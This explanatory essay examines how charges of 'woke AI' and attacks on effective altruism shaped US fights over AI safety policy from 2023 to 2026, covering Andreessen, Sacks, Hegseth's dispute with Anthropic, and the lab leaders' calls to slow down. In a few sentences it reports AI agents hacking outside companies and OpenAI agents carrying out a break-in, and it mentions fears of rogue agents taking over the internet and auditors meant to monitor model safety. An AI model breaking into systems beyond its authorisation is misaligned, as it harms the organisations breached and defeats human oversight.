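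A simple commercial motive explains the silence less well. Andreessen's firm owned shares in OpenAI and xAI, which stood to gain when the government shut down Anthropic's best models. But the limit on GPT-5.6 hurt OpenAI, and the firm's two founders still did not protest publicly, as far as Masnick could find. Either they were loyal to Trump or they thought criticising him would hurt them more than the restriction did. In both cases, politics was affecting what they said about AI by 2026, although it was not the source of their original opinions.

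By August 2026 Sacks was attacking Anthropic over regulation again. In September senior officials began attacking effective altruism by name. Their own government had decided three months earlier who could use Fable 5, so they cannot have objected to every form of government control over AI. They were also hostile to the people who had been asking for such control.

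## What did the charge of "wokeness" add?

Most conservatives own no shares in AI start-ups, and many want the government to test powerful models. The accusation that AI safety is left-wing censorship gave them a reason to distrust the people proposing the tests. Marc Andreessen made a version of this accusation in 2023. By 2026 officials were calling a company "woke" for refusing to let the armed forces use its models in autonomous weapons.

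### From content moderation to AI

In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen dismissed the fear that AI will kill everyone, then turned to the fear that chatbots will damage society with hate speech and misinformation. As a director of Meta, Facebook's parent company, he had watched the same argument over social media from "a front row seat". He thought the governments and activists who had pressed social media companies to remove posts were now making the same demands of AI developers.

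He accepted that no platform can allow everything, since every country bans some material, such as incitement to violence. But he argued that once a company has a system for removing the worst material, officials and pressure groups will keep asking it to remove more, until it suppresses whatever they dislike. He thought the fight over AI would matter far more than the one over social media, because AI was likely to become "the control layer for everything in the world". He told readers not to let "the thought police" suppress AI.

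Gordon (2023) pointed out in *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen* that Andreessen gave no specific example of AI censorship going too far. Companies also had ordinary commercial reasons for setting limits. Microsoft, for example, had withdrawn an early chatbot, Tay, after it began producing racist language.

Still, the power Andreessen described was real. A company can train a model to refuse to help make a nerve agent, and can use much the same methods to make it refuse to write a joke or a political argument. Users cannot easily tell which refusals protect the public and which reflect the staff's taste. Elon Musk was already complaining about "training A.I. to be woke" and considering a rival chatbot called TruthGPT.

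### Two groups that disagreed

The comparison with social media groups people who worry about biased or hateful output with people who worry about extinction, though the two had often been opponents. Goldman (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, describes two camps. One has roots in civil rights, privacy and democratic governance, and works on fairness and accountability. A typical concern would be a hiring program that rejects qualified women. Timnit Gebru, one of effective altruism's early critics, belongs to this camp. The other camp consists of safety researchers, many in Silicon Valley, who fear that people could lose control of advanced AI.

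Andreessen knew about the split, since he wrote in the same essay that the original safety researchers were frustrated with the newcomers and had proposed renaming their own subject "AI notkilleveryoneism". But he called the campaign against hateful speech "AI alignment". Researchers who feared losing control of AI had used that term for years for a technical problem, and his usage made it sound like political indoctrination. Alan Jacobs, in his notes on the essay, objected that Eliezer Yudkowsky "ain't exactly woke".

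Four months later, Andreessen dropped the distinction. His manifesto, as quoted by Axios, lists "trust and safety" alongside "existential risk" as names for the same campaign against technology.

Opponents of all AI rules had some reason to group the two camps together. Both wanted limits on what companies could do, and Joe Biden's executive order gave each something. Goldman reports that both lost their influence in Washington when Donald Trump returned to office.

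### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. Axios (2025) quotes him as saying Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models.

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order published in the Federal Register, targets "diversity, equity, and inclusion". It gives three examples of bias. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and Vikings, when users asked for pictures. Another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of people of other races. A third said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order does not name the models, but conservatives were objecting to a real problem. Google had suspended its Gemini model's ability to generate pictures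 of people in February 2024 after errors like those in the first example.

The order contains nothing about loss of control over AI, pandemics or effective altruism. The word "existential" appears once, in a claim that DEI poses "an existential threat to reliable AI". So in July 2025, the government's complaint about woke AI was still separate from its dispute with people who feared a catastrophe.

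The rule was also mild by the standards of AI regulation. It covered only government purchases, allowed exceptions for national security systems, and let suppliers meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as the standing instructions they give a model. A supplier that broke the terms and did not fix the problem could have to pay for removing its model. But officials now had to judge whether a model's answers favoured "ideological dogmas", and Andreessen's slippery slope argument applies to those officials as much as to activists.

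### "Backdoor Woke AI"

In October 2025, David Sacks linked the charge of wokeness to the complaint about regulatory capture. He accused Anthropic of regulatory capture on October 14, but the posts quoted in news reports did not mention wokeness. Six days later Reid Hoffman, a major Democratic donor, defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys". 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that Sacks responded by calling Hoffman the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump. Sacks added that the real issue was Anthropic's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California".

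According to 404 Media, Sacks was referring to Anthropic's support for SB 53 and its opposition to a ten-year ban on state AI laws. SB 53 does not regulate which political views a model may express, so it could not have made a model woke. The law and the label had California in common, and Sacks used the label while arguing with a Democrat.

Dario Amodei replied the next day in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He cited a January study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found Anthropic's main model less politically biased than most major rivals' models. A Stanford study of how users perceived bias had also rated many other companies' models as more slanted. Amodei chose evidence that suited him, but a conservative institute had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. He conceded that no company's model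 was balanced in every reply, and said that anyone could pick out answers to make a model look biased.

He also listed Anthropic's work for the government, including a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Defense Department. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) quotes him as saying that AI should be "a matter of policy over politics".

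In November Anthropic published more about its efforts to keep its Claude models politically neutral. Fortune (2025) notes that Anthropic said it had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, well before Sacks's attack. Sacks still drew the company into defending its chatbot's politics, although the law he objected to concerned catastrophic risks.

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

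Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, extended the word to military AI. *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to 'woke AI' startup Anthropic* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he said in a speech at SpaceX in January, "Department of War AI will not be woke", using the administration's name for the Defense Department. In late February he gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept the military's terms or lose its $200 million agreement.

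Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for every lawful purpose. Ma (2026), in *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*, reports that Hegseth raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to obtain an unrestricted version. Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump called the company "woke" and "leftwing" and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a category normally applied to firms associated with adversaries such as China.

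In his own post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "corporate virtue-signaling" and of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, according to *Department of War*, a copy on the movement's online forum. A longer extract in Flux's *The Hegsethian jihad against Anthropic* includes his claim that the company wanted to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

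The complaint about a veto is serious because voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and a military that depends on a supplier has reason to worry about limits the supplier sets. Anthropic could reply that a company may decide what it sells and that the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, had already agreed to lawful military use in general.

Neither side of that argument has anything to do with race, sex or a chatbot's political opinions. Opposition to mass surveillance is not especially left-wing, as Peter Thiel's warnings about a surveillance state show. The limits did not depend on effective altruism either. Sam Altman, whom two effective altruists had helped dismiss from OpenAI, told his staff he would push for the same limits, and more than 100 Google employees asked their company for similar ones.

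The Pentagon said it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or removing people from decisions about targets. A source familiar with Hegseth's meeting with Amodei told Gizmodo that Anthropic's limits had not interfered with any operation. If so, the two sides were fighting mainly over who had the final say, and "woke" meant little more than disobedient.

### The campaign of September 2026

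Amodei's warnings set off the next, much larger round of attacks. He wanted a slowdown, which Altman and Musk also backed, along with outside audits and internationally coordinated safeguards, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called for a slower pace, after AI agents hacked several outside companies.

On 14 September Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that robots would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". Scribner reports that Trump compared fears of AI to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he considers himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) writes that this recast the debate in starkly personal terms.

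The X account of the Defense Department's chief technology officer posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", followed by a promise that the United States would remain "AI DOMINANT!" Emil Michael, who holds that office, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Michael, a former Uber executive, had called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" during the February dispute. Sacks described groups linked to the movement as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Conservative outlets joined in, and eNCA cites the phrases "wacky cult" in the New York Post and "The AI Doomsday Cartel" in the Daily Caller.

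The following week a memo began circulating in the White House, and Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy for *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO*. The memo accuses effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and possible machine minds over Americans. A passage headed "The Anthropic knot" describes the links between Amodei, his sister Daniela and her husband, Holden Karnofsky. The memo also mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, and it brings up abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds" without directly tying any of these issues to Amodei.

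AFP, whose report eNCA carried, calls this "a White House memo". Curi and Caputo say its writer is a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House. Their account is more specific, and they had the document. The memo is therefore good evidence of what Trump's allies wanted his staff to believe, but not a statement of government policy.

### What was accurate in the memo?

Effective altruists do care about foreigners, animals and people who do not exist yet. Because they give impartially, most of the money they spend on people goes to poor countries. Singer writes in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026) that donors using charity evaluators such as GiveWell have directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives.

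Someone who believes that Americans owe more to each other than to foreigners has a real disagreement with effective altruism. Many people who give generously still think they have special duties to their family or country. But "foreigners over citizens" misstates the disagreement, because effective altruists value foreigners and citizens equally.

"Shrimp over families" is a bigger distortion. A donor can think that a shrimp matters far less than a person and still pay for a cheap measure that spares huge numbers of shrimp from pain. This sometimes means choosing shrimp over a charity for people, which most voters would find bizarre. But all animal welfare causes together get a far smaller share of pledge donations than global health, which includes malaria nets for families.

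The line about future people fits some longtermists, but it poorly describes the warnings that provoked the campaign. Amodei and Altman worried about systems their companies were already building, which could harm people alive today. A person can also take the possibility of conscious machines seriously without ranking machines above Americans.

The movement's politics gave its opponents more to criticize. Forlini writes that some members have advocated open borders or consider gender a social construct, and that hostile social media posts have used both views. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism conceded to AFP that "our ideas are just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes".

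The weakest part of the accusation is the part Andreessen started with, about offensive speech. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 dealt with it, and a person can want a company to guard against catastrophes without caring whether its chatbot says offensive things.

### The same movement, seen from the left

Left-wing critics attack effective altruism as a creed of the rich. Torres, a philosopher who used to work on existential risk, compares its leaders to televangelists who preach modesty and live in luxury. Among other examples, Torres notes that the Centre for Effective Altruism's parent organisation bought a mansion in Oxfordshire for about $18.5 million, and cites a budget of up to $10 million to promote William MacAskill's book, a figure Torres attributes to a whistleblower at a public relations firm. Torres also objects to "earning to give" because it tells people they may work for harmful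 companies if they donate enough of their pay.

Gyauch-Lewis similarly argues in The New Republic that the Silicon Valley elite embraced effective altruism because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. On this account, the movement serves the people whom the memo's readers were supposed to see as its opponents.

Each side is partly right, since most members lean left and a few billionaires have provided much of the money. Andreessen, Torres and the New York Post have all called the movement or its AI wing a cult. They also suspect that a small, confident group wants to make decisions for everybody else. That objection does not depend on wokeness, and critics who cared mainly about it would have to raise it against venture capitalists too.

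### Cause or recruiting tool?

Musk's record is the best evidence that anti-woke feeling did not cause the hostility to AI safety. By spring 2023 he was complaining about woke AI and planning a chatbot to counter it, yet he supported SB 1047 in 2024 and a slowdown in September 2026. If that grievance turned people against AI safety, he should have been one of its fiercest opponents. Steve Bannon, an opponent of the left, signed the May 2026 letter asking Trump for government approval of powerful models.

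Some of Trump's allies blamed that letter on infiltration. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, they suspected that wealthy donors were hiding behind a conservative front because effective altruists had a role in the origins of Humans First, the campaign group behind the letter. The donors' role is worth investigating, but the Trump loyalists who signed had their own reasons for wanting control over AI companies. An accusation of left-wing bias does not distinguish left from right if it also covers Bannon.

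The culture war may partly explain Andreessen's opposition. Years of watching governments and activists pressure social media companies could have taught him to see anyone who wanted to limit AI as a censor. Guillaume Verdon, the e/acc founder, was also complaining about "woke" companies in March 2023. But the reason Andreessen gave in April 2022 for dismissing fears about alignment was not political.

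Officials and investors mostly used the charge to recruit allies. Sacks had already condemned Anthropic's lobbying as regulatory capture when he called it woke, and Hegseth applied the word to a contract dispute. Trump's allies told Curi and Caputo that Amodei was an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on AI safety. Few Americans knew what effective altruism was, so its critics first had to explain why people should dislike it. They could explain its links to shrimp welfare and veganism much more quickly than the economics of licensing.

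Forlini interprets the campaign as an attempt to discredit anxiety about AI before it led to legislation, and reports that public hostility to AI seems to have grown since the campaign began. She cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. *Politico* published the poll on 16 September, a day or two after the Defense Department's post, so it is a better measure of the public opinion the campaign faced than of the campaign's effect.

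The poll does suggest that the fear had not become partisan. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* that 17% of Trump's voters thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, the same share as among Kamala Harris's. In another survey they cite, 60% of the electorate believed that AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. Robinson told AFP that the attacks had made people "curious to learn about us".

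## Was the target effective altruism or AI safety as a whole?

On 12 September 2026, four leaders of AI laboratories called for slower development. Within days the Defense Department had posted its slogan against effective altruism, although none of the four calls himself an effective altruist. The critics may have disliked the movement and attacked AI safety because the two overlap, or they may have disliked AI safety and come to call anyone who wanted limits on AI an "effective altruist".

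If critics were hostile to effective altruism itself, we would expect them to criticize its charities and leave alone the safety researchers with no connection to it. Critics hostile to AI safety would be more likely to use the name "effective altruism" loosely and ignore the movement's charitable work, such as providing malaria nets.

The psychologist Steven Pinker is an unusually clear example of a critic who objected to effective altruism's AI safety work but not to its charity. Techdirt's *2023* quotes a November 2023 post in which Pinker said he had been a fan of effective altruism until it became "cultish". He would still gladly fund charities that save African lives, but he objected to paying "techies to fret about AI turning us into paperclips". Pinker is a professor and has no venture fund. Most other critics are harder to classify, because the movement's donors funded so much of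 the AI safety field that people who attack one are usually attacking the other too.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks called this overlap a "Doomer Industrial Complex" in November 2025, while he was still the White House's AI adviser. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he blamed it for Americans' distrust of AI and said effective altruist billionaires had built it with $1 billion. He cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and attributed the difference to "propaganda money".

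The $1 billion figure comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict rules for advanced AI or a halt to it. She traces much of their money to Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, with Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, by far the largest source.

At the start of 2024, in the Techdirt essay, Weiss-Blatt estimated that effective altruist organisations had spent half a billion dollars on existential risk from AI since 2014, excluding work on nearer problems such as privacy and jobs. Another summary put the total at $883 million. Neither figure included $665 million that went to the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter. *Test Information Space*, a page of bookmarks, preserves the post in which she added that sum to both figures, raising them to $1.1 billion and $1.5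 billion.

The claim of more than $1 billion therefore depends on treating the institute's money as effective altruist money. Most of the $665 million was cryptocurrency that Buterin gave in 2021. Buterin shares the movement's fear of extinction, but his programme, d/acc, draws at least as much on the crypto world's distrust of central power. Weiss-Blatt also writes in her essay that Elon Musk supplied nearly 90% of the institute's funds, a figure that must exclude Buterin's gift. Musk is not among the donors she and Sacks blamed.

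A narrower version of the claim is sound. Open Philanthropy was the field's main funder, and its money reached influential people. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* showed that it paid for AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* found similar funding in journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg, TIME and the Guardian and pays their salaries, with donations from Open Philanthropy and three other funders close to the movement. Editors at those outlets still decide what to print, but a reader might reasonably want to know who pays the reporters.

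Most of Open Philanthropy's money went to causes other than AI safety. According to Coefficient Giving, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had given $4 billion with the foundation's help by late 2025. The half a billion dollars that Weiss-Blatt counted equals about an eighth of that, and it includes other funders' grants. Her count stops almost two years earlier than Coefficient Giving's, so the true share may be higher.

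Sacks's claim that the money turned the public against AI is the weakest part of his case. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that wealthy donors had spent a decade trying to persuade elite institutions, and that paying for social media videos was a change of strategy. One of those videos, an episode of the science channel SciShow sponsored by the campaign group ControlAI, drew 1.8 million views. But a strategy that was still new in spring 2026 can hardly explain the distrust Sacks complained about in November 2025. China and the United States also differ in many ways besides philanthropy.

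Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes in defence of effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's fears "are not the ones the billionaires talk about". They worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs. If he is right, the public's main fears were not the one the donors were paying to spread. Sacks's account attributes all these fears to one campaign, as one would expect if the target were criticism of AI in general.

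### Who gets called an effective altruist?

During the debate over SB 1047, someone posted a list of the bill's supporters with links to effective altruism, including groups that Tallinn funds. Garry Tan of Y Combinator replied, "EA just doing EA things", according to Fortune (2024). That was a fair enough description of the groups on the list.

Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* went further and claimed that almost every relevant party outside the movement opposed the bill. It had good evidence of opposition, including from hundreds of academic researchers. But the bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose standing comes from helping to invent modern AI. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also endorsed it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, which argues the supporters' side, the union's letter to the governor was mostly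 about AI copying performers' voices and taking their jobs. A later letter from people in show business was more specific about existential risk, and one of the bill's allies there, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, is a long-standing effective altruist married to the former OpenAI director Tasha McCauley. The movement therefore had friends in Hollywood, but the union's fear for its members' work gave it a reason of its own to support the bill.

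Two years later, the term "effective altruist" covered more people. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) claimed to have found a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown. The article appeared in the *Stanford Review*, a student paper that Peter Thiel co-founded and Sacks once edited. Its chronology begins on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents. On 23 July, two congressmen, one from each party, introduced AI bills in the House. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of the frontier AI labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the government to slow the development of automated AI.

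Two nonprofits helped to organise the letter, and Wang looks for effective altruists behind them. One of the nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards, has two leaders, and good evidence links one of them, Page Hedley, to the movement. Hedley has had an account on the movement's forum since 2015, spoke at one of its conferences in 2016 and later worked as a director at Longview Philanthropy, which took $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund.

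The evidence about the other leader, Steven Adler, is much weaker. Adler gave to a political committee that gets most of its money from a group Anthropic funds, and he once worked at the Roots of Progress Institute. Wang calls the institute's founder, Jason Crawford, a "fellow effective altruist". Crawford is best known for promoting industrial and technological progress, and has written about the progress movement and effective altruism as separate communities that disagree about risk. Wang is therefore treating Adler's job at an organisation that promotes technology as evidence of a plot to slow it down.

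Wang also notes that both congressmen had received donations from Anthropic. This is reasonable to report about two legislators who write AI bills, but it is evidence of a company's influence. The speed of the response is poor evidence of premeditation, because the break-in was real and no campaigner had arranged it. Legislators and frightened employees would probably act within days of such news.

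Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) links the employees who signed the letter to effective altruism through their future wealth. It estimates that well over $100 billion could become available for charity when the AI companies go public, and describes billions flowing into "a movement that asks americans to care less about america". Some of these employees are effective altruists and will give accordingly. But the signatories were endorsing a view about AI, not about where to donate.

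### Musk and Altman

Two of the industry's most powerful men are the best evidence that a person could turn away from effective altruism and still fear AI.

Elon Musk recommended William MacAskill's book in 2022 and signed the pause letter in 2023. He supported SB 1047 even though it covered his own company, xAI. Astral Codex Ten gives much of the credit for Musk's support for the bill to Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI who ran the Center for AI Safety, one of the groups behind the bill. Musk was therefore taking advice from someone at the centre of Weiss-Blatt's map a few weeks after endorsing Trump.

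Musk drifted away from effective altruists more than he campaigned against their ideas. His later hostility was directed at other targets. He attacked "woke" chatbots, sued Sam Altman and OpenAI, and in May 2026 lobbied Trump against the order on voluntary testing. That lobbying is hard to reconcile with his support for a much stricter state law, unless he trusted California's legislators more than Washington's officials or disliked the order's terms. But he could have done all of this while still thinking AI was dangerous.

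Altman had a more personal reason to resent effective altruism, since two effective altruists had helped dismiss him. In 2023 he called the movement badly flawed and asked the Senate to license the most capable models. His company, OpenAI, then opposed SB 1047, so his warnings did not always lead him to support a particular law. By September 2026, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), OpenAI was pressing for mandatory national safety requirements and for international agreement on when development should "slow or stop".

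### The calls to slow down

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, describes how three other AI executives responded to an essay by Dario Amodei on Saturday 12 September. At ten in the morning, Amodei published the 3,800-word essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warning that rogue agents might take over the entire internet in as little as six months. An hour later Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Altman agreed at half past twelve. At seven in the evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay's direction correct but said the details needed work. Berkowitz writes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, which overlooks his signature on the 2023 letter.

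The four did not propose to stop. Altman said that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and preparing safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use) take time and money. Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside each frontier laboratory, with offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this. Amodei also conceded that democracies could slow down only by the length of their lead over China, since a longer delay would put Chinese projects ahead.

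These executives also had selfish reasons to speak. Members of Congress were pleading with the Speaker to stay in session and act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that a public commitment to safety may have been the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Still, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell its shares that year because it had too much safety work to do, and such a delay is costly.

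The industry was not unanimous, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta pushed back against a coordinated slowdown. Sacks responded late that night by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season "psyop".

Sacks was suspicious of OpenAI as well as Anthropic, even though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is clearly not an effective altruist. This is consistent with the idea that safety was the target. But the attacks that followed were selective in a way that neither explanation accounts for. Musk had endorsed Amodei's essay within an hour, yet the memo that circulated in the White House made Amodei the villain, and Curi and Caputo report nothing in it about Musk. A source close to the administration told them that Amodei embodied a "globalist approach to innovation". They also report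 that the White House and its allies thought Anthropic had too many "Biden-era liberals" on its staff. So whether Trump's allies treated a warning about AI as effective altruism depended partly on who gave it.

Some critics rejected both effective altruism and AI safety but treated them as separate. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous, and added, "What they say about AI safety is also bullshit."

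### The government asks for auditors

The administration then adopted a modest version of what the executives had asked for. Six companies signed an AI accord with the White House before the end of September, and on 3 December they agreed dates for carrying it out. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, names them as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta is Zuckerberg's company, and Nvidia is run by Jensen Huang, to whom Trump had described the danger as a hoax.

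*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. The White House said that the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which describes in neutral language the fear that AI agents will escape human control.

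One of the task force's vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Defense Department official whose office had posted the slogan against effective altruism. Eleven weeks later he attended the meeting where the companies accepted safety teams and auditors.

The commitments are weak because they are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor hired by a company may also see far less than Amodei's resident evaluators would. A government under pressure from worried voters might have wanted to appear to oversee AI while doing little. But if officials had thought AI safety was entirely nonsense, they could have refused to endorse it at all. Instead, they accepted several of its practices, provided these were not labelled effective altruism or required by law.

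### What the critics' firms bought

Venture investors made a similar distinction, funding companies focused on safety while opposing safety regulation or effective altruism. In September 2024, while Andreessen Horowitz was opposing SB 1047, it joined other investors in putting $1 billion into Safe Superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever had founded the company in June, seven months after he voted to dismiss Altman, and had said that a safe superintelligence would be its only product. In February 2026 Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, helped lead a $30 billion investment in Anthropic, although Thiel had spent more than a year warning that the Antichrist might come as an effective altruist. Later that month Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of hiding behind the movement's rhetoric.

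Marc Andreessen's firm invested in a laboratory that sells only AI safety, which it should have avoided if he rejected AI safety altogether. Thiel's firm invested in Anthropic, which would be the worst choice for an investor avoiding effective altruism because it had more of the movement's early money and staff than any rival.

Neither purchase proves admiration, because venture firms buy what they expect to rise in value. Sutskever is one of the most accomplished researchers in the field, Anthropic was growing very fast, and partners other than Andreessen and Thiel may have made the decisions. A stake in Anthropic would also gain value if Sacks were right that regulation would protect the company. But the purchases do show that the firms were willing to own part of a company that worked on safety voluntarily.

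In public, Andreessen and Thiel have mostly fought controls that other people would impose, such as a licence, a state law or a world government. Sacks drew the same distinction when he challenged the laboratories to slow down "voluntarily". This explains how an investor could see a safety laboratory as a good investment and still regard safety campaigners as a threat. It also explains why critics used "effective altruist" loosely, since many of the people campaigning for laws were effective altruists and critics could make the rest sound like them.

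### Dropping the name and keeping the work

Under these conditions people had good reason to avoid the label. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined Anthropic early and helps shape its model's character, said the movement was "not a theme of the organization". Curi and Caputo report both remarks and note that Dario Amodei has told interviewers he is not a member of the movement.

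These statements are about a name and an organisation's culture, and they don't show how much of the philosophy the speakers share. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, is a leading effective altruist who now works at Anthropic. An outsider may fairly suspect that the company is managing its image before a share sale. But plenty of people do come to dislike a movement they were once close to, and if a critic treats every denial as concealment, nothing can disprove the accusation. Anthropic's conduct is easier to judge than whether its leaders are effective altruists, and the company has kept asking for safety laws and outside evaluators.

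Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, about a week after Sacks's attack, but the dates do not suggest that it changed its name to escape the criticism. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) recounts that the foundation's leaders debated a change in February and showed the new name to staff in October. They wanted to attract donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna, people kept confusing the foundation with better-known organisations, and "open" referred to a degree of transparency it no longer practised.

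The foundation's account of its name change does not mention effective altruism, though it keeps the movement's test for choosing causes and says the mission has not changed. The old name did not contain the words "effective altruism" either, so the new name is weak evidence that the foundation was distancing itself from the movement. The omission from the account is slightly better evidence, because the foundation had an obvious chance there to associate itself with the movement if it wanted to.

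Among the rank and file, AI safety seems to have separated from effective altruism without much planning. Olvera (2026), who came to effective altruism because of global poverty and later worked on AI policy, describes the separation in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*. She writes that AI safety has grown large enough to have its own training programmes, and that many people join because they care about AI, with no interest in effective altruism. In practice, she says, it is "becoming a separate movement". Most of the people she knows in AI safety study computer chips, cyberattacks or how models fail, and many would rather not be called "AI safety" either.

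Olvera also objects that a loud minority who think AI will probably kill everyone has come to represent both groups. MacAskill was disappointed by *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that makes that case. Olvera's account is one insider's impressions, and she has an interest in making the field sound moderate. But if new recruits are joining AI safety from outside effective altruism, an attack on effective altruism will miss a growing share of the people who want AI to be safer.

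### Is the charity a front?

Zachary Robinson, replying for the movement, says that effective altruism is not AI safety and that global health has received much more money for years. But Weiss-Blatt argues in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* that global poverty was always the public face of a movement whose core cared about existential risk.

She supports this with old forum posts from the movement. MacAskill wrote in 2012 that, for anyone who takes the arguments about existential risk seriously, alleviating poverty "is dwarfed" by reducing that risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered only for drawing people into "the actual plot". Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, was uneasy that so much of the public material was about malaria nets when the core members he met mostly ranked the far future first. He said that, with some exaggeration,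 the structure resembled "a conspiracy or a church".

The quotations are damaging, and they help explain why critics do not accept the distinction between the two groups. Some leading members thought poverty was easier to advertise. But they were posting on public forums, so they were probably not trying to hide a plan, and in the same message MacAskill defended saving lives in poor countries as worthwhile in itself. Yudkowsky was never typical, since he had taken up AI before the movement existed. A movement can also contain people who disagree about what matters most.

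The spending supports Robinson. GiveWell reports that it directed $397 million to its recommended programmes in a single year. Weiss-Blatt first counted about $500 million from all the movement's funders for existential risk from AI, over roughly a decade. If the malaria nets were only there to attract recruits, donors spent far more on recruitment than on work on AI risk.

Some effective altruists readily credit their movement with starting concern about AI safety, though, and Sacks would probably agree that it did. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist whom eNCA quotes from the movement's New York conference, at first found its interest in AI off-putting. He now thinks that without the movement's "pioneers" nobody would take the issue very seriously.
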